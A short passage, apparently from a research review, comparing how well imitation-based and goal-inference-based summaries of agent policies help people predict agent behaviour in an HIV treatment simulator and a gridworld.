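which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. For the imitation summaries of Lage and colleagues, it gives 0.27 for HIV treatment and 0.23 for the gridworld. For the goal-inference summaries, it gives 0.11 and 0.21. The imitation summary was therefore about equally useful in both environments, and the difference between the environments came mainly from the goal-inference summary.

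Most of these studies also used tasks that people knew or could learn in a few minutes. The HIV simulator is the only environment in the table that researchers deliberately made unfamiliar, by disguising the names. With the better of its two summaries, people predicted about four of nine treatments correctly, compared with just over two expected from guessing.
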